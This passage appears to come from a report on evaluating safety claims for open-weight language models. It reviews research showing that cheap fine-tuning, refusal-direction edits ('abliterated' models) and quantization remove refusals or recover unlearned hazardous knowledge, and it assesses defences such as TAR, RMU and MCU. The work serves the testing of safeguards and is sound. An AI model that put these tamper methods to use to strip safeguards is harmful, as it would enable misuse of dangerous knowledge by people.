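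Lermen and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model's abilities. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals, apparently without reducing its abilities. By comparison, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35% to 55% of requests when given a simple jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. When Meta released Llama 2, it described its safety training and its testing with hostile prompts at length, but Lermen and colleagues note that it did not discuss fine-tuning by people who want to remove the safeguards.

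The cost of removing safety training soon fell. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports using standard methods to remove it from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and from the eight-billion-parameter version in five minutes for under $0.50. These figures are not exactly comparable with Lermen and colleagues' $200 budget, which also paid for creating the training data. Still, *Badllama 3* describes an overall trend from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. An attack budget that looks realistic when a developer writes a safety case may soon buy much more fine-tuning. This matters for openly released weights because the developer cannot recall them.

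### TamperBench

These studies used different models, training data and scoring, so their figures are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues created TamperBench to test many models with the same procedure. They ran it on 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have only been pretrained, and others had also been post-trained. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

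They tampered with each model in nine ways:

- Two used harmless data, to reproduce accidental damage. One changed all the weights and the other trained a LoRA adapter.
- Two used openly harmful data, again with one changing all the weights and the other training an adapter.
- One used harmful data in French, because earlier work had found that fine-tuning in one language can weaken refusals in others.
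- Three were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful data that includes jailbreak prompts, so that it learns to give in to them.
- One left the weights alone and altered the model's internal representation of the request as it ran.

For each of the eight methods that involve training, software searched for the most damaging settings in 40 trials per model, for a total of about 6,700 runs. The ninth method used fixed settings because each run took seven to eight times as much computing as fine-tuning. For each pair of model and method, Hossain and colleagues kept the highest StrongREJECT score from the runs that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value.

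All 21 models failed, each rising above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering that preserved most of the model's ability. Among models with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defence, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. The average over the malicious methods was nearly as high, between 0.82 and 0.85, so an attacker would not have needed to pick the most effective one.

The most elaborate attacks were only slightly more effective than ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging method for 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with an adapter. Fine-tuning on harmless data again weakened refusals, but by less. An attacker who uses ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data therefore gives up little effectiveness, so developers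 cannot assume in a safety case that removing refusals takes unusual expertise.

#### The models with added defences

Of the five defended models, two were trained with methods that disrupt the internal activations associated with harmful answers, and the other three were trained against simulated attacks. Most were about as vulnerable as the undefended model. One, which uses a method called CRL, had a worst-case score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It did somewhat better under harmless fine-tuning, with an average of 0.26 compared with 0.35.

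A model defended with TAR, the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did best. Its worst case was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and after malicious tampering it refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Part of the gap arose because the TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving the letter the test asked for. When Hossain and colleagues ignored the format, its score rose only to 24%.

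Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. None of the 21 resulting versions resisted the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities. Two of the defences did better after being tuned against a much weaker attack, with few training steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, for example, tuning Booster, one of the two, cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But every version of the two defences scored at least 0.82 after full-strength fine-tuning with an adapter. A claim of durable refusal that is true for a very small b may therefore be false for a modest one.

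#### Base and post-trained models

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version indicates how much protection is left after tampering. Post-trained Qwen3 kept a little protection. After malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76, with a worst case of 0.85, while the base version averaged 0.84, with a worst case of 0.89. The post-trained model refused somewhat more often, and its harmful answers were slightly less specific and convincing.

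For Llama 3, the difference was reversed. The post-trained models usually scored higher than the base models, clearly at one billion parameters but only slightly at three and eight billion. At eight billion, both versions refused 10% of requests after tampering, but the post-trained one gave better answers to the rest because the training that had made it a good assistant also helped it answer harmful requests.

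Interpreting a model's score after fine-tuning requires knowing its score beforehand. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so its final 0.90 reflects weak initial refusals as well as the effect of fine-tuning. The post-trained models in all three families kept too little protection to support a claim that their refusals survive fine-tuning.

#### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models, which would be little help to someone planning serious harm. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a shorter test on two larger models. After harmful fine-tuning with an adapter, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. They tried only one or two kinds of tampering, with 30 trials each. The results are too limited to establish how resistance changes with size, but they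 give no sign that larger models resist better.

An independent evaluation published in April 2026 found the same weakness in Kimi K2.5, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators cut its refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of fine-tuning. The data analyst in the cyber safety case described earlier has up to $1,000 and several weeks, which is enough money and time to do the same. The analyst might lack the evaluators' skill in training models, but could download a modified copy if someone else had shared one.

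#### What a reviewer can conclude

The results rebut the claim that refusals survive fine-tuning for the models tested, if the safety case assumes an attacker with at least the budget used in the tests. They also give strong reason to doubt the claim for other models, because refusals failed across several developers, many model sizes and various defences. A developer who believes a new model is different would need to run the same test on it. The results do not rebut an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious harm, because a high StrongREJECT score does not establish that the answers would be really useful to a criminal.

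### Shallow safety training

Researchers have offered three explanations for why so little fine-tuning is enough to undo refusal training. One is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of their tests with harmful requests. They then made the base version, which has no safety training, start its replies with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. A model can therefore seem safe even if training has changed little more than the start of its replies.

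To see whether safety training had worked in this way, they compared the safety-trained and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. If the two models give the next token v the probabilities p(v) and q(v), the difference between them is the KL divergence:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum covers every possible next token, and D is zero when the models' predictions are identical. D was large for the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

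The probability of a whole answer is a product, which shows why this matters:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

As a made-up example, suppose safety training has reduced the first factor to 0.001 and left the second at 0.7. The product is 0.0007, so the model looks very safe. If fine-tuning raises the first factor to 0.9, the product becomes 0.63, even though the rest of the answer hasn't changed.

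Fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens of an answer fastest. The loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it, so the loss is about 6.9 when p is 0.001 and 0.36 when p is 0.7. An unlikely token therefore produces a large loss and a large gradient. Qi and colleagues measured the gradients during harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found them much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

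"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tests whether fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing the first few tokens of a response. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers reached 88.9%. When the training limited how far the first five tokens could change, the rate reached only 4.6%. This is good evidence that the opening tokens are important. The limit doesn't protect open-weight models, though, because anyone who downloads the model can train it without the limit.

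The shallowness of refusal training is probably only part of the reason fine-tuning removes refusals. Qi and colleagues trained a version of the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 57.0% to 4.5% with this training. Yet fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove the model's refusals. If depth were all that mattered, the deeper training should have given more protection.

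More recent work suggests that how far safety training reaches into a reply varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard one, and much of the gain comes well after the opening. The resulting models were harder to mislead with a harmful opening, but that is an easier test to pass than fine-tuning. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. A model may therefore continue a harmful answer even while its activations mark the content as harmful.

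### A few internal directions

The second explanation concerns those activations. At each step of its computation, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the average point for harmful requests and the average point for harmless ones, then took the direction from one to the other.

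"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's activations largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the model answer harmful requests it had previously refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

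They could also make the removal permanent by editing the weights, with no harmful examples and no training. The edit has rank one, the lowest rank a LoRA adapter can have, so a very small adapter can hold this kind of change. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% with its usual system prompt and 79.9% without it. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one when the weights are released.

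People now share models edited in this way, often under the label "abliterated", so a user can download one without any skill in fine-tuning. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that such models had almost no safeguards in a pilot test of how AI models respond to terrorist misuse.

Researchers dispute whether a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks some ability, and found a different direction for each. Adding these directions to the activations had similar effects, which the paper attributes to a shared core, but removing them showed that refusal has several components. According to the review of earlier work in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and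 colleagues separated the direction for recognising harm from the one for refusing, so a model may still recognise that a request is harmful after it has stopped refusing.

The simpler method still works on some newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and used it to steer them towards or away from refusal. For a safety argument, the exact number of directions matters less than the fact that a small change can disable most refusals. Arditi and colleagues showed that changing a direction is sufficient to do this, but the work on directions doesn't establish whether ordinary fine-tuning removes refusals in the same way.

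### A wrapper over intact abilities

The third explanation is that fine-tuning often leaves an ability in place and adds a thin layer that changes when or how the model uses it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call this layer a wrapper. If C is the original ability and g the wrapper, the fine-tuned model still computes C(x) for an input x, then applies g to get g(C(x)).

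The researchers studied this mainly in small artificial models, because nobody knows exactly which abilities a large language model has. In one experiment, they took a model that could already count how often one letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. If every training string contains exactly three more b's than a's, the model can get the right answer by counting the a's and adding three, without learning to count b's. It would do perfectly in training and fail on strings without that pattern.

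Jain and colleagues found wrappers of this sort inside their models. In many cases, removing a few weights or neurons restored the old ability. They could also read the old answers from the activations of a model that no longer gave them. When they fine-tuned such a model on some of its original training data, it recovered the old ability after only a few updates, much faster than it would have learned it from scratch.

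If refusal is a wrapper, fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests only has to stop the wrapper from working, without teaching the model chemistry or hacking. That would explain why ten examples can affect requests on hundreds of other subjects. Jain and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose could remove a safety wrapper by accident, as the experiments with ordinary data suggest.

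Findings about counting letters may not hold for refusing dangerous requests. Jain and colleagues ran their most realistic experiments on language models trained on simple children's stories, and they warn that real abilities will not fit their definition as neatly as the artificial ones did. The best support for the wrapper idea from a large model is indirect. Llama 2-Chat 70B kept its scores on general tests when it lost its refusals, which fits the idea, but general tests cannot show whether the model also kept every dangerous ability it had before safety training.

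## Testing whether unlearning removed the knowledge

A developer who relies on unlearning to claim that a model *cannot* help with something dangerous usually cites a low score on a test of the subject. But a model can score low even if the knowledge is still in its weights. An attacker would then only have to get the model to use that knowledge, rather than teach it the subject again.

### What a WMDP score measures

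Researchers often measure unlearning with WMDP, a set of questions that specialists wrote for *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). To avoid publishing truly dangerous information, the specialists asked about related knowledge, such as research that precedes a dangerous step or one component of a cyberweapon. The version in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

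Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy on average. The tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as its answer. This method records an answer even if the model would have written a refusal.

Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, so the public score seems a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge. A high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Li and colleagues infer from a low score that the model probably lacks the knowledge.

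*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on that inference. The paper compares two unlearned copies of a model with a copy trained to prefer refusals to correct answers on the WMDP subjects. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions, and the unlearned copies scored 29.9% and 29.5%. The refusal-trained copy scored lowest, at 27.9%, even though refusal training is not meant to remove knowledge.

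### How unlearning methods work

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, which makes the text more probable. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the material to forget, by changing the weights from θ to θ + η∇L. The loss is −log p, which has no upper limit as the probability p approaches zero. Cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001, for example, raises the loss from 4.6 to 6.9. Training can therefore keep raising the loss long after the text has become improbable, damaging the model's other abilities. To limit this damage, developers often combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on material to retain, a method called gradient difference.

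Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Let r be a text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. In the derivation by Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, NPO multiplies each gradient-ascent step by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The setting β controls how quickly w falls as the text becomes less probable. At the start r is 1, so w is also 1. If β is 1, w falls to 0.18 once the text is ten times less probable than at the start, and to 0.02 at a hundred times less probable. The training therefore does little more to a text after suppressing it.

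Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal activations. For each token of the forbidden material, it trains the model to reduce

‖h − c·u‖²

where h is the activations at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c sets how far to push. A second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. The later layers then receive something like noise when the forbidden topic comes up, and the model tends to write gibberish. To do this only for the forbidden topic, the model presumably still has to recognize it.

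RMU grew out of CUT, a similar method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its accuracy dropped sharply on introductory virology and computer security, which people also need for defensive work.

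Li and colleagues also tested for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. As a further test, they ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answers to two questions from a larger model. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

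"The WMDP Benchmark" acknowledges that CUT, its unlearning method, does not prevent relearning in open-weight models. It recommends CUT mainly to providers, who can apply it after a customer has fine-tuned a model and before the customer uses it. A safety case for a fine-tuning API therefore has to state whether unlearning happens before or after fine-tuning, since a customer who fine-tunes an already unlearned model may undo the unlearning.

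### Testing on facts that fine-tuning cannot teach

If an unlearned model's score rises after fine-tuning on dangerous material, the knowledge may still have been there, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that avoids this problem.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning removes this fact completely, the resulting weights should not depend on which year is correct, apart from random variation in training. In information theory, this means that the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y share no information:

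I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate whether information remains by the following procedure:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into two parts, T and V.
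4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.
6. Fine-tune the original model on T and test it on V in the same way, for comparison.

Because T contains no information about V, fine-tuning on T can't teach the model the facts in V. If the unlearned model answers questions about V correctly after this fine-tuning, those facts must have already been in its weights, and training on T undid whatever kept the model from giving them.

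Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains a model on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts came from dated historical events, MMLU and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. Each run used 628 facts for T and 157 for V. They considered only unlearned models whose accuracy on the material to retain had dropped by no more than 5%. They then calculated

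recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning) / (original model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning)

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material the model was supposed to retain fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still recovered much of the material RMU was meant to remove.

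#### Correcting for guesses

The recovery rate makes unlearning look somewhat worse than it is, because it gives credit for guessing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scores 61.6% after fine-tuning. The recovery rate is 61.6 / 70, or 88%. But a model that knew nothing would score 25%, which is already a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting chance from both scores gives

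(61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 36.6 / 45 ≈ 81%

The unlearned model has recovered 81% of the accuracy above chance, so most of the knowledge has come back. A reviewer should ask for the raw scores, which are needed to correct for chance.

#### Checking the test itself

Deeb and Roger tested whether their procedure could detect knowledge they knew was still in a model. They taught the model randomly invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then made it suppress some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the layers that held them intact. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of those quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

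They also applied normal unlearning to birthdays that they had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods but remained high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same training on T, so the two methods may have removed most of the information. Facts added late seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Successful unlearning of invented facts is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove dangerous knowledge, which a model usually acquires in pretraining.

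### Ten examples and sixteen steps

Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on just ten examples, none of which covered the knowledge to be forgotten, can restore most of the tested knowledge. The RMU model's biology score rose from 30% to 62%, compared with 64% for the original model. After correcting for chance, that is about 93% of the original accuracy. The NPO model reached 53%, or about 70% after the same correction. General ability hardly changed. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples fully restored the biology score for both methods.

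Two changes to the RMU model also recovered knowledge without fine-tuning. Removing certain directions from the model's activations raised its score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score. Deleting the 0.9% of the model's weights most responsible for the suppression raised the score to 54.0%. Neither change could have taught the model thousands of facts about biology, so these results are strong evidence that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

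The result also limits what the earlier robustness tests can show. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the RMU model's activations, they too scored close to chance, so a failed search of the activations does not establish that the knowledge is gone from the weights. The earlier prompt search had failed against CUT, but an improved version raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%.

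A WMDP score can show that unlearning didn't remove knowledge, but not that a recovered model would give an attacker useful help. With the improved prompts, the RMU model could hold a conversation again and picked many correct options in the multiple-choice test, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

Che and colleagues found the same weakness across more methods. They fine-tuned the best model from each of eight unlearning methods in several ways and report using at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples. For every method that preserved the model's general usefulness, they recovered more than 30 percentage points on the biology questions. A single update raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

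The table shows results for five of them. The tampering column shows the best result from fine-tuning and the other attacks on weights or activations. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of longer answers. The original model scored 0.78.

| Method | Biology score after unlearning | After the best tampering | Quality of longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 70% before any unlearning | 71% | 0.78 |
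| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 0.12 |

TAR resisted best, but the unlearned model struggled to write fluently, so its low score after tampering is weak evidence of successful unlearning.

Fine-tuning tests can also inform claims about models whose users have only chat access. Che and colleagues compared two kinds of fine-tuning with five prompt attacks on 65 models. The better fine-tuning result matched or exceeded the best prompt attack on 64 models, and matched or exceeded a private set of attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. All 65 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so results may differ for other models. Still, a developer could use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might extract.

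### Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

If a model regains the knowledge after only a few fine-tuning updates, that suggests unlearning didn't remove it, but doesn't prove it, because a model without the knowledge might learn it just as quickly. The best comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge and receives exactly the same fine-tuning.

Let D be the fine-tuning data, a_U(D) the unlearned model's accuracy afterward and a_N(D) the accuracy of the model that never had the knowledge. If the two models are otherwise alike, the difference

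a_U(D) − a_N(D)

measures how much the unlearned model's leftover knowledge contributed. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 60% after 50 updates, while the comparison model reaches 28% after 50 updates and 60% only after 5,000. Most of the rise in the first 50 updates is then relearning. If both models reach 60% after 50 updates, there is no sign of leftover knowledge, and the data has taught it to both.

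Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made this comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They made classifiers unlearn a set of unusual airplane pictures, then fine-tuned the classifiers only on pictures that were meant to be retained. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods. A classifier trained without those pictures stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

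The choice of unusual pictures was important because a classifier can usually recognize a typical airplane picture even if it wasn't trained on that picture. A high score on typical pictures is therefore weak evidence that the classifier retains information about them. Testing language models raises the same problem because they can infer some facts from others. If a chemistry student could work out an answer from permitted textbooks, a model's correct answer isn't evidence that unlearning failed.

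Retraining a large language model without the dangerous material is expensive, and it is often unclear which documents taught the model a particular subject. Deeb and Roger's split can avoid the need for a retrained comparison model. If the facts in V can't be inferred from those in T, a model that never knew them should stay near chance on V after training on T, so the tester knows the baseline in advance. The tester still needs a comparison model when the facts overlap or when the fine-tuning data covers the tested subject directly. A developer who filtered the training data to keep a model from learning the knowledge may already have one.

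This comparison tests whether unlearning removed the knowledge, not whether the model is safe to release. An attacker can also use budget b to teach the model the knowledge from scratch. If the attacker can get the data and run all 5,000 updates in the invented example, the safety claim may fail even after perfect removal. Removal still helps, because it forces the attacker to find the missing material and do the extra training.

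### Why harmless data revives forgotten content

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data can bring back the forgotten knowledge, an effect called benign relearning. A company could cause this by accident when training the model on its own documents, just as it could accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that when harmless data restores forgotten knowledge, the form of its sentences matters more than how closely its topic relates to what was forgotten. Earlier research found greater recovery from closely related data, but its datasets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. It also measured recovery at one fixed point, although recovery can rise and fall during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of updates and recorded the highest recovery, most of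 the advantage of related data disappeared. In one benchmark, meaningless Latin filler text led to about as much recovery as text on the forgotten subject.

They then separated topic from form using a dataset about 200 fictitious authors. A model unlearned the facts about ten of them, and the researchers tested whether it would again give those authors' full names. They tried fine-tuning it on two kinds of data:

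- other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born
- questions asking for the full names of different authors, in wording similar to the test questions

The similarly worded questions about other people brought back the forgotten names more consistently than questions about the same authors did. In one comparison using gradient ascent, the similarly worded questions brought back names after only a few updates, while questions about the same authors brought back none even after many. This is surprising because the questions about the same authors contained the forgotten names.

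Yoon and colleagues found that training an unlearned model on data worded like the forgotten material changed its weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten material itself. A plausible interpretation is that unlearning had taught the model to fail on a particular form of question, and training on that form reversed this. They reduced the effect by paraphrasing the material into varied forms before unlearning it. The main experiment used invented facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning, so its results may not fully apply to knowledge from pretraining.

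Developers therefore need to check more than the topic of the fine-tuning data. Even if a customer's data contains no biology, fine-tuning on it could undo some or all of the unlearning. Tests should include fine-tuning on harmless data in several formats, especially formats that resemble the questions used to measure forgetting.

### Hiding knowledge inside the model

Analysis of models' internal units supports the idea that many unlearning methods hide knowledge rather than erase it. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each unit raised or lowered the probability of an answer the model was meant to forget. Unlearning usually did more to strengthen the units that opposed the answer than to weaken the units that supported it, as erasure should have done. The model had learned to suppress knowledge that was mostly still there, which resembles the "wrapper" explanation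 for refusal.

Yang and colleagues designed a method, SSIUU, that penalizes the growth of this opposing influence. They tested it on facts about celebrities in the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Before fine-tuning, every unlearned model scored 0% on the facts it was meant to forget. They then fine-tuned each model on a tenth of those facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose to 68% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, 53% for RMU, 18% for NPO and 15% for SSIUU. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, accuracy was 13% for SSIUU and 14% for RMU.

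SSIUU reduced relearning but did not reliably prevent it. Its advantage over the best existing method was small on Llama and larger in one test on a Qwen model, where accuracy rose to 5% with SSIUU and 23% with NPO. But when the researchers fine-tuned that Qwen model on 30% of the forgotten facts, accuracy with SSIUU rose to 29%.

### How far the newest methods get

Xiao and colleagues offer another account of why relearning is fast, and a method based on it. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the most variation, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses in direction k after n steps is approximately

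1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·n)

where σₖ² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. To take made-up values, if c·σₖ² is 0.5 for a major direction, ten steps reverse 99% of the change. If it is 0.005 for a minor direction, ten steps reverse only 5%. A thousand steps would reverse 99% there too, although Xiao and colleagues argue that minor directions vary so much between examples that training on related data may never restore them properly.

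Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the major directions from the calculation that drives unlearning, so that the changes fall mainly on the minor ones. It was combined with two earlier techniques and tested on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's split. Unlearning lowered the biology score from 64.0% to 22.8%, and fine-tuning on T raised it only to 26.4%. With RMU alone, fine-tuning raised the score to 49.8%. General ability on MMLU stayed almost unchanged with the combined method, at 64.5% compared with 65.1%.

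In the main comparison, no other method kept the biology score as low after fine-tuning as the combination that included MCU. Much of the improvement comes from the earlier techniques, since the same combination without MCU reached only 29.7% after fine-tuning. On the cybersecurity questions, adding MCU lowered the score after fine-tuning from 37.2% to 31.6%, but adding a different method to the same earlier techniques lowered it to 28.5%. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the progress depends on the explanation behind MCU.

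Xiao and colleagues also tried a stronger attack on their own method, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. The biology score rose only from 23.9% to 28.0%. The method also limited recovery in models from two other families, with eight or nine billion parameters.

This evidence comes from the method's inventors and rests on few questions. They used 203 on cybersecurity and 144 on biology, and held out only a fifth of them for V, so V has about 29 biology questions. A difference of three or four points on so few questions could easily be chance. A developer who wants to rely on MCU needs outsiders to attack it with other data, more updates and different forms of fine-tuning, because its forerunner, RMU, also looked robust in its inventors' tests.

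Siddiqui and colleagues reached a related conclusion with their image classifiers. Unlearning was easy to reverse when the method left the weights close to their original values, and harder to reverse when it moved them farther away. Adding random noise to the weights and then repairing the damage with permitted data was among the most resistant approaches. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and results from a small image classifier don't show that the same approach will work on a large language model.

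### Recovery through compression

People often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, commonly through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Researchers have found that quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge in language models without any fine-tuning.

The likely reason is that rounding erases the small weight changes made by unlearning. Suppose a weight is 0.412 in the original model and unlearning changes it to 0.431. If quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both become 0.4. When this happens to enough weights, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original. Siddiqui and colleagues think large language models are especially vulnerable because they have so many parameters that unlearning can work by changing each one very slightly.

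In tests on image classifiers, fine-tuning restored knowledge of unlearned images but quantization did not. Resistance to one kind of change therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested MCU against quantization, so its good results after fine-tuning don't show that the unlearning would survive if a user only compressed the model.

Many users of open-weight models routinely compress them, which requires no harmful data or intent. A developer should repeat the WMDP test on the compressed versions that people are likely to use. This takes far fewer resources than searching for the most damaging fine-tuning settings, and a large rise in the score would contradict the claim that the knowledge is gone.

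### Judging unlearning by what it removes

Unlearning can still be assessed despite these failures. Deeb and Roger recommend that developers state whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to reach, and then test that claim. Removal is a useful standard because it also protects against attacks nobody has invented yet. No prompt, adapter or change in precision can extract a fact that the weights no longer contain. If the fact is only hidden, the developer has to defend against each new way of extracting it.

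One reasonable objection is that safety doesn't require removal, because remaining traces of the knowledge might not matter if recovering it took more resources than any realistic attacker has. Deeb and Roger accept this in principle. But developers have often overestimated how hard hidden information is to reach, and the experiments with ten examples or one update give little reason to expect recovery to be that hard. A developer who claims only that recovery is impractical has to defend a particular budget b, as with any other claim about resistance to tampering.

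Passing Deeb and Roger's test doesn't prove removal either. If unlearning hid each fact separately, fine-tuning on the facts in T might not recover those in V. A method that made fine-tuning difficult could also keep the score on V low while leaving the knowledge in place. Testers can look for the second problem by checking whether the model learns T normally and by trying many training settings. A high score on V is therefore much stronger evidence that the knowledge remains than a low score is that it was removed.

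The test also works only for facts that are independent of one another. Deeb and Roger had to leave out WMDP questions that tested skills or relied on the same information. Skills such as programming are harder to divide, since practice on one set of problems helps with another. In a safety case about cyberattacks, a developer could use the test to support a claim that a model has lost specific facts, but would need separate evidence that the model can't find and exploit a vulnerability.

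## Judging safeguards trained to resist tampering

Refusal training and most unlearning methods fail after a little fine-tuning, so an obvious fix is to train the safeguard to withstand fine-tuning. If that worked, the developer of an open-weight model could answer the objection that fine-tuning removes the safeguard, without controlling who downloads the model or how they use it. The best-known attempt is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

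### How TAR works

TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, for example, the developer first pushes the model's activations on the forbidden subject towards random directions, much as RMU does. The developer then trains the model in two nested loops:

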